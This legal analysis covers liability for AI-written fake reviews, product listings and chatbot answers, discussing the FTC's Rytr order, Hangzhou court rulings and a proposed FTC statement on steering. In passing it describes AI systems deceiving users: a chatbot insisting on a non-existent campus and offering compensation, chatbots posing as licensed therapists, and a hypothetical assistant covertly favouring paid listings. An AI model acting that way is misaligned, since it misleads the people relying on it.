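Two commissioners voted against the order. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) traced the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops it supplied knew the truth, but their customers did not, and the Court held the company responsible for giving the shops the means to commit a fraud. Ferguson argued that the FTC had stretched this doctrine to cover any product someone might misuse, which would include pencils, printers and word processors.

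Ferguson found support in copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy television programmes illegally, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses. He accepted that the seller of a dual-use product could be liable under Section 5, but only if it knew or had reason to know that the customer would use it to break the law.

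He added that the complaint threatened free speech by restricting a tool that helps people write. That concern has some merit for honest reviewers, but the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

Ferguson also wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no more than a trivial legitimate use. The commissioners therefore disagreed about the facts as well as the law. The majority inferred misuse from how the tool worked and how many reviews it generated. Ferguson thought a customer could start from a draft and correct its mistakes, and he noted that the FTC had not identified any published review generated by Rytr. That was a real gap, because the complaint describes reviews of garage door firms in thirteen named cities, and one would expect an investigator to have looked for some of them online.

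### Three situations in which a supplier is liable

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. By then Ferguson was the agency's chairman. On 22 December he and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted to set the Rytr order aside, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, describes this as the first FTC action to implement the plan.

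The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* refers repeatedly to innovation, but its reasoning depends on the finding that Rytr's alleged conduct did not violate Section 5. The two commissioners considered the burden undue because they saw no violation to correct, and they did not argue that innovation excuses deception. They recognised at least three situations where a supplier may be liable for means and instrumentalities, and found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of them.

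A supplier may be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they then use on consumers. In a 1963 appeals court case, for example, a supplier gave retailers misleading list prices, which the retailers repeated to their customers. The commissioners wrote that the 2024 complaint did not accuse Rytr of creating deceptive material, but only accused its customers of possibly using the tool to create it. That is not quite accurate, because the unfairness charge expressly accused Rytr of having "created false and deceptive written content". The commissioners could have made the better argument that a draft misleads nobody until someone posts it.

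Liability is also possible if the product is inherently deceptive. Earlier cases involved punchboards and push cards, games that shops used to sell goods through illegal lotteries. The commissioners considered a product with a legitimate use to be different, and wrote that the complaint itself acknowledged such a use for the tool, creating an editable first draft. But in the paragraph they cited, the FTC alleged only that the tool produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews" quickly and with little effort. The FTC had not conceded in 2024 that this was a legitimate use. The commissioners' conclusion is still reasonable, since someone who has used the shampoo can correct the draft.

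Finally, a supplier may be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5. Ferguson's example was Waltham, a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm. That firm led people to believe Waltham had made its clocks, and Waltham knew this but did nothing. The commissioners thought the figures from Rytr's records came closest to showing such knowledge. But the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone had published the reviews, let alone used them to deceive.

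This is the strongest part of the order, although the facts might have supported a better complaint. A firm that can see in its records that one subscriber generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies has good reason to ask why. It is unknown whether anyone at Rytr had looked at those records before the FTC investigated. "Reason to know" ought to cover a firm that deliberately avoids looking, but the commissioners did not say how closely a developer must watch its customers. If it need not watch them at all, it could easily defend itself by pleading ignorance.

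No court reviewed either the ban or its withdrawal, so a later commission could return to the majority's view. For now, the 2025 order is the best guide to what the agency will do.

### The benefits of a first draft

The commissioners rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint did not show that Rytr had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, and did not properly weigh the benefits. They relied largely on the second dissent from 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024). Holyoak argued that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews that users would post unread. She asked why Rytr would have offered up to three versions if it expected nobody to compare them.

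Holyoak also thought that invented details could be useful. A dog owner might not have considered shedding until the draft mentioned it, then realise that the dog was shedding more than before and write a more informative review. This is plausible, but it requires a reviewer who has used the shampoo on their own dog and corrects the flattering sentence. Someone in a hurry may leave it in, and an otherwise honest customer will then mislead readers.

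The result of the balancing depends heavily on which harms and benefits one counts. Holyoak counted the value of the whole package, including the convenience of unlimited text across more than 40 uses. The majority considered only the review tool, and in effect only its heaviest users. A fairer comparison would weigh the extra harm of unlimited reviews against their extra benefit. An honest customer may want help with a few reviews a month and gains almost nothing from being able to produce 10,000.

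Holyoak therefore had good reason to call the ban too broad. The FTC could have ordered Rytr to limit the number of reviews per user and to ask about the user's experience before drafting a review. That would have prevented the handbag seller from using the tool as before, while still allowing Holyoak's dog owner to use it. The commissioners who set the order aside did not consider a narrower version because they had concluded there was no violation.

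### Pencils do not make things up

The comparison with pencils and word processors is a sound objection to banning everything that somebody might misuse, but it describes Rytr less well. Rytr's software supplied the shinier coat and the roofer's two years of good service, details that someone faking a review with any of the products on Ferguson's list would have to invent.

A ghostwriter is a closer comparison. Suppose one sells testimonials without asking whether his clients have ever used the products. He could say that they were free to correct his drafts, and a client who ordered one review might well have done so. That excuse would fail if a client ordered 39,200 in a month, and the ghostwriter would know what was going on because he would have written every review himself. A software firm can produce the same reviews without any employee reading one, so there may be nobody to notice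 that they are misleading. The doctrine's knowledge requirement developed in cases where people handled the misleading goods or licences and could notice.

The legal standard also depends on who wrote the invented details. Ferguson himself quoted a 1999 FTC statement that the originator of a misleading representation is liable for passing it on with "reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". The FTC could meet that standard fairly easily if Rytr was the originator, but if the subscriber was, it would have to show what Rytr knew about the subscriber. Holyoak considered the subscriber the originator, because users chose the tone, decided whether the review would be favourable, and could revise it or leave it unposted. Her argument is good for a tool whose output someone has to copy and paste, but users may lose each of those choices when an agent writes and publishes by itself.

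### The Hangzhou judgment

The Chinese case concerned a tool that wrote posts for a well-known social media platform, where users share recommendations that make others want to buy something, which people in China call "planting grass". The platform's rules require posts to describe real experiences. Two companies jointly ran the tool as a website, a phone app and a mini program inside the messaging service WeChat. Reports of the case do not name the companies or the platform.

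The tool's menus offered recommendation posts, travel guides and headlines under names associated with the platform. The China Youth Daily journalists 刘 and 邹 (2026) describe in *当“种草笔记”由AI生成，还能信吗* how a user entered a product's name and main features, clicked "one-click creation", and within seconds received several hundred words in the voice of an ordinary customer. The companies promised text that matched the platform's tone.

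The platform sued for unfair competition. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in its favour in February 2025, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling in August. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) covered the appeal judgment that month, but it attracted wide attention only when the court publicised it in May 2026. The companies had to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) for the platform's losses and expenses (EHangzhou, *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*, 2026). Memberships cost between 40 and 168 yuan (Jiang, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, 2026), so the award equals about 600 memberships at the top price.

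The judges first decided that the platform had something the law protects. It had spent years and a great deal of money building up a collection of posts based on real experience, which attracted users and merchants. They regarded this as a competitive interest under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. They then weighed four factors:

- The product was a generative AI service, because a simple instruction produced a complete text.
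- Its commercial purpose centred on this particular platform, so it was not a general writing tool.
- It encouraged users to produce and publish posts that did not reflect real experiences.
- The companies made money from it through paid memberships.

From all four factors, the judges found that the companies had not taken the reasonable care expected of a generative AI provider. The first and last factors apply to almost every commercial AI writing tool, so the second and third must have mattered most.

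The companies argued that their technology was neutral and that users determined the content through their instructions and decided what to do with it. Zhang Zongbin, who worked on the case as a judge's assistant, told 刘 and 邹 that AI technology is neutral but its application is not. The relevant factors were how and where the companies used it, whom they targeted and whether they profited. This answer is sensible because the companies had made choices before any user typed anything. They named the menus, wrote the slogans and designed a form that asked about the product but not about the user's experience of it.

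The distinction between targeted and general tools does less for the platform's readers, because a general chatbot can write the same fake post if someone asks for one in the platform's style. 刘 and 邹 also interviewed a man who runs several restaurant-review accounts and often does not visit the restaurants. He gives an AI tool the merchants' details about the food and decor, and it adds flavours, atmosphere and personal feelings. The judgment would not prevent this if his tool is a general one. The distinction makes more sense as a rule about blame, since the developer of a general tool has done less to bring about any particular fake.

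Chinese courts can also hold the deployer responsible. The state broadcaster 央视新闻 reports in *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026) that a software company used AI to produce tens of thousands of supposed reviews of its industry's products, including a rival's. People who searched for the rival's stock-keeping software found these articles, which led them to the company's own website. A court in Wuxi ordered the company to pay the rival 3,000 yuan. A developer's liability therefore need not replace that of the business that publishes the text.

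### Why the two developers fared differently

The FTC acts for consumers, so its case against Rytr depended on harm to people who might read the reviews. The claimant in Hangzhou was a platform protecting its business. Harm was easier to prove there because the statute allowed the court to treat the credibility of the platform's posts as a commercial asset, and to find unfair competition without deciding whether any particular reader had bought a bad product. The platform also had better evidence of use. The dispute began after it discovered that people had posted invented recommendations written with the tool, while the FTC never pointed to a published Rytr review.

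The developers' conduct also differed. Rytr's review tool was one of 43 and was not designed for any particular website. Users had to copy the text and find somewhere to post it. The Chinese companies built their menus around one platform and encouraged users to publish there, even though the platform's rules required posts to reflect real experiences. Rytr was not entirely neutral, since "Testimonial & Review" was a separate feature with its own form, which let people request a review without saying anything about their experience. But the complaint quotes no slogan urging users to post fakes.

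If Rytr had used such a slogan, the outcome in the United States might have been different even under Ferguson's approach. He cited a 2005 Supreme Court ruling against Grokster, whose software let people share music and films. The software had lawful uses, but Grokster was liable because it had distributed the software to promote copyright infringement. Both this approach and the Hangzhou judges' third factor let a court consider how the developer promoted the tool as well as what it could do.

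The standards still differ when there is no such promotion. The FTC's third situation requires the provider to have some reason to know what its customers are doing, whereas the Hangzhou judges asked whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Zhang suggested that such care includes warning users about the limits of AI text, prohibiting its use for false information and respecting platforms' rules. According to Song and Wang, in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court cleared a generative AI firm over a hallucination because the firm had taken reasonable care.

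### The American rule on fake reviews

Fake reviews remained unlawful after the Rytr order was withdrawn. MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* notes that about five weeks before the complaint, the FTC had issued a rule against phony reviews, including those generated by AI. The rule, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a consumer review that materially misrepresents that the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. A business also may not buy such reviews of its own products if it knew or should have known they were false.

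A shop owner who generates twenty reviews of her own shampoo and posts them under invented names therefore breaks the rule, whatever software she used. Because this is a specific trade rule, the FTC can seek a fine even for her first offence, though it must still prove knowledge as usual. The rule does not cover a false product claim in an ordinary listing, but an agent could easily break the rule by adding a testimonial from an invented customer.

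The ban on creating or selling fake reviews could be read to cover developers of review-writing tools. The FTC did not test that reading against Rytr, which had stopped offering its review tool before the rule took effect. The present commission would probably resist that reading, because it has just decided that Rytr's customers, rather than Rytr, might have created deceptive material.

### If the tool writes listings

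A tool that writes general product listings has a much more obvious honest use than a review generator. Rytr also generated product descriptions, which the FTC did not object to in 2024. If the seller of the hypothetical kettle traded in the United States, it would be directly liable for its agent's "BPA-free" claim. Whether the tool's developer would also be liable depends on which of the three situations applies.

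The developer has literally supplied a seller with a deceptive statement to use on consumers, much as the supplier in 1963 provided misleading list prices. Under the reasoning in the Rytr order, the FTC would probably answer that the seller made the statement with the developer's tool. That answer is harder to defend for an agent than it was for Rytr, because the seller did not choose the claim, see a draft or decide to post it. If the developer also runs the agent on its own servers, it has done nearly everything except own the product. However, no American court or agency has yet decided a case on this basis. A supplier who knowingly sends out false price lists is also more obviously at fault than a developer whose model occasionally generates a false claim.

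The listing writer is not inherently deceptive, because it can produce accurate listings from accurate data, but one of its features might be. If the developer added a button that inserted a higher "was" price without checking what the seller had charged before, the button would have hardly any honest use, so the FTC could object to it without objecting to the rest of the product. For the same reason, an unfairness claim would be much stronger against the button than against the whole tool, which has considerable benefits for honest sellers.

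The developer's knowledge is the most promising basis for holding it liable. Knowing that AI models sometimes hallucinate is probably not enough, since that would make every developer liable from the first day. But if forty sellers complain that the tool keeps adding "BPA-free" to kettle listings and the developer leaves it running, it has good reason to know that other sellers will publish the same false claim. It need not suspect those sellers of dishonesty, because a seller can violate Section 5 without intending to deceive. In this respect, a listing tool with a known fault may fit the third situation better than Rytr did, since the FTC had to guess what Rytr's subscribers were doing with their drafts, while an agent's developer can see that the listings are public.

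The argument would be different in China under the Hangzhou factors. Many listing tools target one marketplace and advertise that their text suits its search system. That targeting would count against the developer, but it should not be enough without encouragement to publish false material, because a marketplace benefits from well-written, accurate listings. The marketplace's complaint would be much stronger if the tool's form required only a product name and the developer promised a full list of safety features in return.

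## The Federal Trade Commission's AI cases and its position on agents

Since September 2024 the FTC has taken action against many companies that sell AI products, nearly always over their own advertising. The cases show how a developer may advertise an AI tool that writes listings, but they barely address who is liable when the tool invents details in a listing.

The campaign began with five actions the FTC announced on the same day. Three were against businesses that promised people a passive income from online shops (Claims Journal, 2024). The other two were against Rytr and DoNotPay, a company that advertised automated legal services. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Her successor, Ferguson, withdrew the Rytr order but kept bringing cases about exaggerated claims for AI, which lawyers call "AI-washing". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing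 action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen such cases between 2024 and 21 May 2026.

The FTC's list of technology announcements from early 2025 to July 2026 includes five of these cases. The table adds Rytr for comparison.

| Company | Product | Source of the disputed statements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | "AI lawyer" | The company's advertising | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
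| accessiBe | Software to make websites accessible to disabled people | The company's advertising | $1 million |
| Workado | Detector of AI-written text | The company's advertising | Order to support its claims with evidence |
| Air AI | Telephone agent, sold with business coaching | The company's sales claims | Marketing ban and $50,000 |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | "Active Listening" marketing service | The companies' sales claims | Nearly $1 million |
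| Rytr | Review writer | Drafts that the software wrote for subscribers | Ban, later withdrawn |

Seven of the last eight cases in DLA Piper's count involved claims made to other businesses. In those cases the FTC treated the deployer as the victim. That approach helps a seller who bought a listing tool on false promises, but not the shopper who later reads the listing.

### Workado's 98 percent

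Workado sold a program for detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text. The company advertised it as 98 percent accurate and said it had developed the program using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content.

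The comparison to a coin toss may be slightly unfair. The 53 percent in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) refers to non-academic text that AI had generated. If the test included no human writing, it could not show how often the detector mistook human writing for AI text. A detector that caught half of all AI text and never made that mistake would be better than a coin toss, though still far short of 98 percent.

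The order became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make any claim about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, describe it on its website within a day of making the claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment.

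The detector also made a false statement to a customer each time it labelled a machine's text as human. But the FTC objected to the advertised accuracy, not to the individual answers, so the same wrong answers would apparently have been lawful if Workado had advertised 53 percent accuracy.

A developer that advertises its listing writer as "98 percent accurate" would need similar evidence, and tests on novels would not support a claim about product listings. Even if the figure is true, a shop that uses the tool to publish 10,000 listings with one safety claim in each will publish about 200 false claims. An order like Workado's against the developer would not affect the shop's own liability for them.

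### Air AI's conversational agent

Air AI's main product, marketed as "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff, was much closer to the agents discussed here. According to the FTC's complaint of August 2025, Air AI sold it with business coaching and claimed that buyers would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days and that some were making a million. ConsumerAffairs reports that the company promised unsuccessful buyers two to three times their money back but rarely paid. Some buyers allegedly lost as much as $250,000.

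In March 2026 Air AI and its owners accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the defendants could not pay, CFO Dive reported. They will pay $50,000. Some individual buyers allegedly lost about $250,000 each.

The FTC's charges concerned what Air AI told entrepreneurs about earnings, refunds and the product's performance. If one of those entrepreneurs, a plumber, had used the agent to answer his phone and it had promised a caller a free repair, the settlement would not help determine whether the plumber or Air AI was liable for that promise.

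No known FTC case decides who is liable for a false commercial statement that an agent invented and published on its own. The Rytr case came closest, because the company's software invented details, but subscribers chose whether to publish them. Sayyed mentions two other cases, against Evolv and IntelliVision, but they also concerned claims about what AI products could do.

This is probably because an advert for an AI product is a fixed text that the FTC can compare with test results, whereas a hallucinated listing may reach only a few buyers before someone corrects it. The deployer's own liability may also be too obvious to need a special AI case.

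### The proposed statement on steering

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that extends its approach from the advertising of AI systems to their design. President Trump had told the agency in December 2025 to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC's two commissioners, both Republicans, approved the draft.

The FTC infers from AI companies' marketing, including slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", that the companies have promised, expressly or by implication, the best output their technology and resources allow. It adds that people have come to trust these systems. Its evidence, as summarised by the law firm Steptoe, includes one developer's finding that consumers accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. The FTC concludes that a reasonable consumer expects an AI system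 to pursue the user's objective, so a company that secretly makes the system pursue a different one is likely to be deceiving its users.

The company's motive makes no difference. The FTC mentions profit, a wish to shape public opinion, and compliance with state law as motives (Reed Smith, 2026). The agency's examples are mostly political. One is a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. Another is a company that alters results to avoid liability for discrimination under Colorado's AI law.

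A company may prioritize other objectives if it tells users clearly. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) calls the standard for such disclosures "fairly demanding". A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, and a single notice that the company later moves into the fine print probably isn't either. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

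The proposed statement generally excludes errors caused by the limits of the technology (Inside Privacy, 2026), which leaves a gap for tool developers and model providers. The approach in Workado covers a developer that exaggerates its product's accuracy, and the proposed statement covers one that deliberately distorts the output. Neither covers a developer that makes modest claims and whose tool mistakenly adds "BPA-free" to a kettle's description, although means-and-instrumentalities liability might still apply if the developer knew about the fault.

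### Objections to the draft

Sayyed's main objection is about evidence. He regards most of the slogans as puffery, obvious exaggeration that the FTC has long ignored. He argues that the agency's own policy requires surveys or similar proof that consumers see an unstated promise in the slogans before it can read one into them. The 90 percent figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but not what they believe about how companies train their models. This objection is persuasive because someone who accepts an answer unchecked may still assume that the company has told its model to stay within the law and to speak well of the company's other products.

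Sayyed also criticises the FTC's choice of examples. The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once, often in ways users expect, and admits in a footnote that acceptable objectives may be hard to distinguish from misleading ones. Yet it exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why they do not mislead users, while its examples of improper steering all concern left-wing aims. He would apply one rule to every undisclosed objective, regardless of political leaning.

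A more basic criticism is that no neutral model exists for a company to distort. It appears in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), which those two groups wrote with the Electronic Frontier Foundation. After a model's initial training, its developers still have to teach it how to answer questions, and that requires choosing which answers they prefer. The groups consider those choices protected speech. They compare the proposal to a federal agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer.

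That argument is strong when applied to contested history or marriage advice, but it has little force when applied to a false statement about a kettle's plastic. The groups accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, and that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause commercial injury. Even if they defeated the whole proposal, the law on false listings would still apply.

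Other critics object to the draft's attempt to override state law. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, so an AI system that complies with a state's discrimination rules does not mislead them. It adds that only Congress can override those rules, not a policy statement. Sayyed sees no real conflict, because a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its users that it does. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the draft.

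The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and no final version was known by early December. Even a final version would not bind the courts. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

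### A shopping assistant that favours paid listings

The proposal's most direct use in commerce may be against AI assistants that recommend products. Suppose a shopper asks one for the best quiet kettle under $50. The assistant compares kettles and finds that a $38 one suits her better than a $46 one. But the seller of the $46 kettle pays the assistant's operator a 10 percent commission, and the operator has instructed the software to favour products that earn a commission. The assistant recommends the $46 kettle as "the best choice for you". She pays $8 more than she needed to, and the operator receives $4.60.

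Even if everything the assistant tells her about the kettle's features is true, calling it "best" is deceptive, because she asked for the kettle that suited her and the operator had secretly added another criterion. Under the proposed statement, this would probably be unlawful steering. The FTC's announcement emphasises ideology, but the agency also names profit as a possible motive and says motives are irrelevant.

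The operator could avoid the problem by clearly disclosing, beside the recommendation, that the seller pays for the kettle's position. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. A general notice that "some results may be sponsored" also seems too weak, because the shopper would not learn from it that payment put this kettle ahead of a better one.

The objections to the draft mostly don't apply here, because whether a seller paid is a matter of fact, and nobody has to define accuracy or find a neutral model. Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to verifiable facts, which would still cover this case. The case probably doesn't need a new theory, since the FTC told search engines in 2002 and again in 2013 to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones.

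The shopper's expectations would depend on whose assistant it was. Shoppers don't expect a kettle seller's chatbot to recommend a competitor, so the seller need not disclose that the chatbot favors its goods. An AI company that presents its assistant as the shopper's adviser leads shoppers to expect recommendations made in their interest. A marketplace falls in between, because shoppers know that it sells advertising but may still take "best for you" literally.

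Liability would fall first on the firm that decided to favour paid listings. If a marketplace added that instruction to a model it rents, the model provider would not have done the steering. The case is harder if the operator asks only for more revenue and the software learns on its own that recommending commissioned products brings it in. The FTC targets deliberate design, and the operator could say that it never designed the preference. But it chose revenue as the objective without telling the shopper, which should be enough to make it liable, particularly once the pattern shows in its sales records.

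### The chairman's remarks and the states

Ferguson has addressed agents more directly than the draft does. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he argued that describing agents as if they were people helps companies avoid liability, and that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls this the clearest message on the subject from an administration official so far, and also mentions reports that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, mainly over security incidents. The remarks and reported investigations are signs of the agency's priorities but do not settle any point of law. Ferguson's example is also easier than the kettle case, in which the seller told its agent to write a listing but never told it to say "BPA-free".

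The FTC seems unlikely for now to make new rules on the subject, which could let it fine first offenders. In January 2026 Mufarrige said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the FTC's rulemaking plans, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider.

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer protection laws, and some can seek fines for a first violation. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain such figures in future. The case, like Workado's, concerned a developer's advertising.

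In August 2025 Texas also began investigating Meta's AI Studio and Character.AI, two services on which people can talk to AI characters. The attorney general said that chatbots had posed as licensed mental health professionals and made up qualifications, much as Aesthetify's chatbot did for its two directors. But users create many of the characters, so a court would first have to decide whether the false qualifications were the company's own statements or those of the user who designed the character.

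## A chatbot's false answer and the duties of the model provider

A Chinese man surnamed Liang asked a general AI app about a university and got a false answer. He had not designed the chatbot himself, unlike users who create characters on Meta's and Character.AI's services. The Hangzhou Internet Court, which also ruled on the fake recommendation posts, dismissed his claim against the company that ran the app. The company had also built the app's language model, so the ruling bears on what a model provider owes people misled by its model.

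The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment dismissing the case had already taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so the January 2026 date given for the dismissal by Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, must be too late. Neither side appealed. The court had not published the judgment by February 2026, so lawyers have relied on the court's summaries.

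### The invented campus and the promise

The fullest account is by the People's Court Daily journalists 宋 and 吴 (2026). Liang accepted the user agreement and registered in March 2025. On 29 June he asked the app about applying to a particular university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang said this was wrong, the app insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved false. He then gave it admissions details from the university's own website, and it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there but claimed only 9,999 yuan.

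Liang argued that the promise bound the company. The court disagreed, reasoning that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make its own promises or act as the company's agent or messenger. It also found that the company had not used the model to set or convey any intention to pay, and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. The court added that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer, given how people generally understand such software and do business.

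Most of this reasoning depends on facts that would be different for a shop. A seller who lets an agent quote prices and confirm orders is using it to convey the seller's intentions, and customers have good reason to think so. The ruling is therefore little help to a shop that wants to avoid honoring a discount its chatbot offered.

Liang also argued that the false answer had wronged him. The court first had to choose between Chinese product liability, which does not require fault, and the general rule in article 1165 of the Civil Code, which does. It chose the general rule because it regarded generative AI as a service. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard, that its answers are not usually very dangerous, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control them. It added that liability without fault might hold back the industry.

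The argument about purpose and quality standards works for a chatbot that answers questions about anything, but much less well for a tool that writes product listings. That tool has one purpose, and a tester can compare each listing with the product data. A Chinese court could still call the tool a service, but the court would need a better reason.

### What the company had done to prevent errors

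Liang said that because of the false answer, he had missed the chance to apply and had spent money checking facts and going to court. Because these losses were purely financial, rather than injury or damage to property, the court could not treat the harm as unlawful in itself and asked whether the company had breached a duty of care.

It described three duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. The provider must also warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and do so immediately where important interests are at stake. Finally, it must take the measures against errors that are usual in the industry. For ordinary inaccuracies, the provider must make an effort to prevent them but does not have to guarantee the result.

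The company had put warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in a prominent place on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. According to CTILS, the model had also gone through China's required security filings and assessments. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care. The lawyers' account suggests that the court had in mind professional questions about personal safety or property as the ones that need a specific warning beside the answer, though one could argue that choosing a university is important enough to deserve one too.

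Liang would have lost even without this finding. He offered no evidence that he had missed an application or suffered any other loss, and the court concluded that the false answer had not materially affected his decision. He had spotted the mistake during the conversation. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the decision requires users to prove both fault and actual harm. The decision leaves open how the court would treat a careful provider whose error did serious damage.

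If the court had applied product liability, the warnings might have mattered less. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe an earlier Chinese case about a car's automatic emergency brakes. The manual said the system only assisted the driver, but that court still found the system defective because it did not provide the safety consumers could reasonably expect.

### Why a seller's chatbot is different

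Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake, while the Chinese AI company owed nothing. The main difference between the cases is the subject of the question. Air Canada had made the refund rule itself and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. The Chinese company knew no more about the university's campuses than anyone could find online. People ask a general chatbot about every subject, and the Hangzhou court thought the company could not technically check every answer for accuracy. A shop's chatbot mostly deals with the shop's own goods and terms, which the shop can list in advance.

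The airline's chatbot also helped to sell tickets, whereas the answer about the campus did not promote anything. Consumer law on misleading trade therefore fits Liang's complaint poorly. It would apply if the same app gave a false price for its own paid subscription, because the AI company would then be an ordinary seller.

The promise of 100,000 yuan looks more like the airline case, because both chatbots said that the company would pay. But Liang had not bought anything in reliance on the promise, unlike the airline's passenger, who had bought tickets because of the chatbot's reply.

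The courts also disagree about how much people should trust these systems. Xiao Wan, a senior judge of the Hangzhou court, wrote in a comment on the case that the public should treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching, and check what it produces. The judges in Hamm expected customers to believe a clinic's chatbot. Both positions are reasonable in their settings, since a careful person can check a university's campuses on its website, but the clinic's customers were already on the clinic's website.

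### Negligence and a buyer who has lost £30

A model provider usually has less direct contact with the buyer than the company in Hangzhou had with Liang. The buyer of the invented kettle, for example, saw only the seller's listing and never opened the model provider's app.

To win a negligence claim against the provider in England, she would have to show that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law compensates. The false "BPA-free" claim has cost her at most £30, and English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. A provider that did not know about her or the kettle is very unlikely to have done so. German law reaches a similar result because its general rule on negligence protects health, property and similar rights but not money as such.

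Her position is better if the kettle fails to switch itself off as promised and ruins her worktop, as in the Californian example. Negligence law readily covers damage to property, but she would still have to identify something careless that the provider did. A hallucination alone is unlikely to be enough, but it might be careless to release an update after tests showed that it invented safety features far more often than the previous version.

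Liang saw the warnings that protected the company in Hangzhou on his screen, but the kettle's buyer saw none, because the provider's warnings went to the tool developer and perhaps the seller. The provider could reasonably argue that it relied on those businesses to check product claims, and a court would probably accept this for a general model with honest documentation. The argument would be weaker if the provider advertised its model for publishing listings without human review. The FTC's proposed statement of July 2026 concerns deliberate steering, so it would add little here.

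A model provider that builds its own listing tool is also a tool developer. It knows what the text is for and can make the agent leave out safety claims that the seller's data does not support. Its duties should be judged as those of a tool developer, even though it also trained the model.

### Product liability and the new European directive

American courts have long hesitated to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by readers who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in a case about a boy's suicide. She allowed product liability claims against Character.AI's developer to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in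 the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A false statement in a listing seems closer to an idea in a book, though a lawyer could argue that a missing fact-check is a software defect.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further because it expressly treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but existing software may come under the new rules if it is substantially modified after the 2026 date. This could matter for models that change every few months.

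An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive covers only these losses, and only those of individuals:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
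- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

The directive does not cover a buyer's purely financial loss. Under its recitals, such a loss does not trigger liability by itself. A buyer therefore cannot use the directive to recover the £30 she spent on a kettle that was not what the listing promised, or the saving she expected because the listing gave a false former price. Nor can a competitor use it to recover lost sales. Since most misleading listings cause only financial losses, the directive will rarely apply to them.

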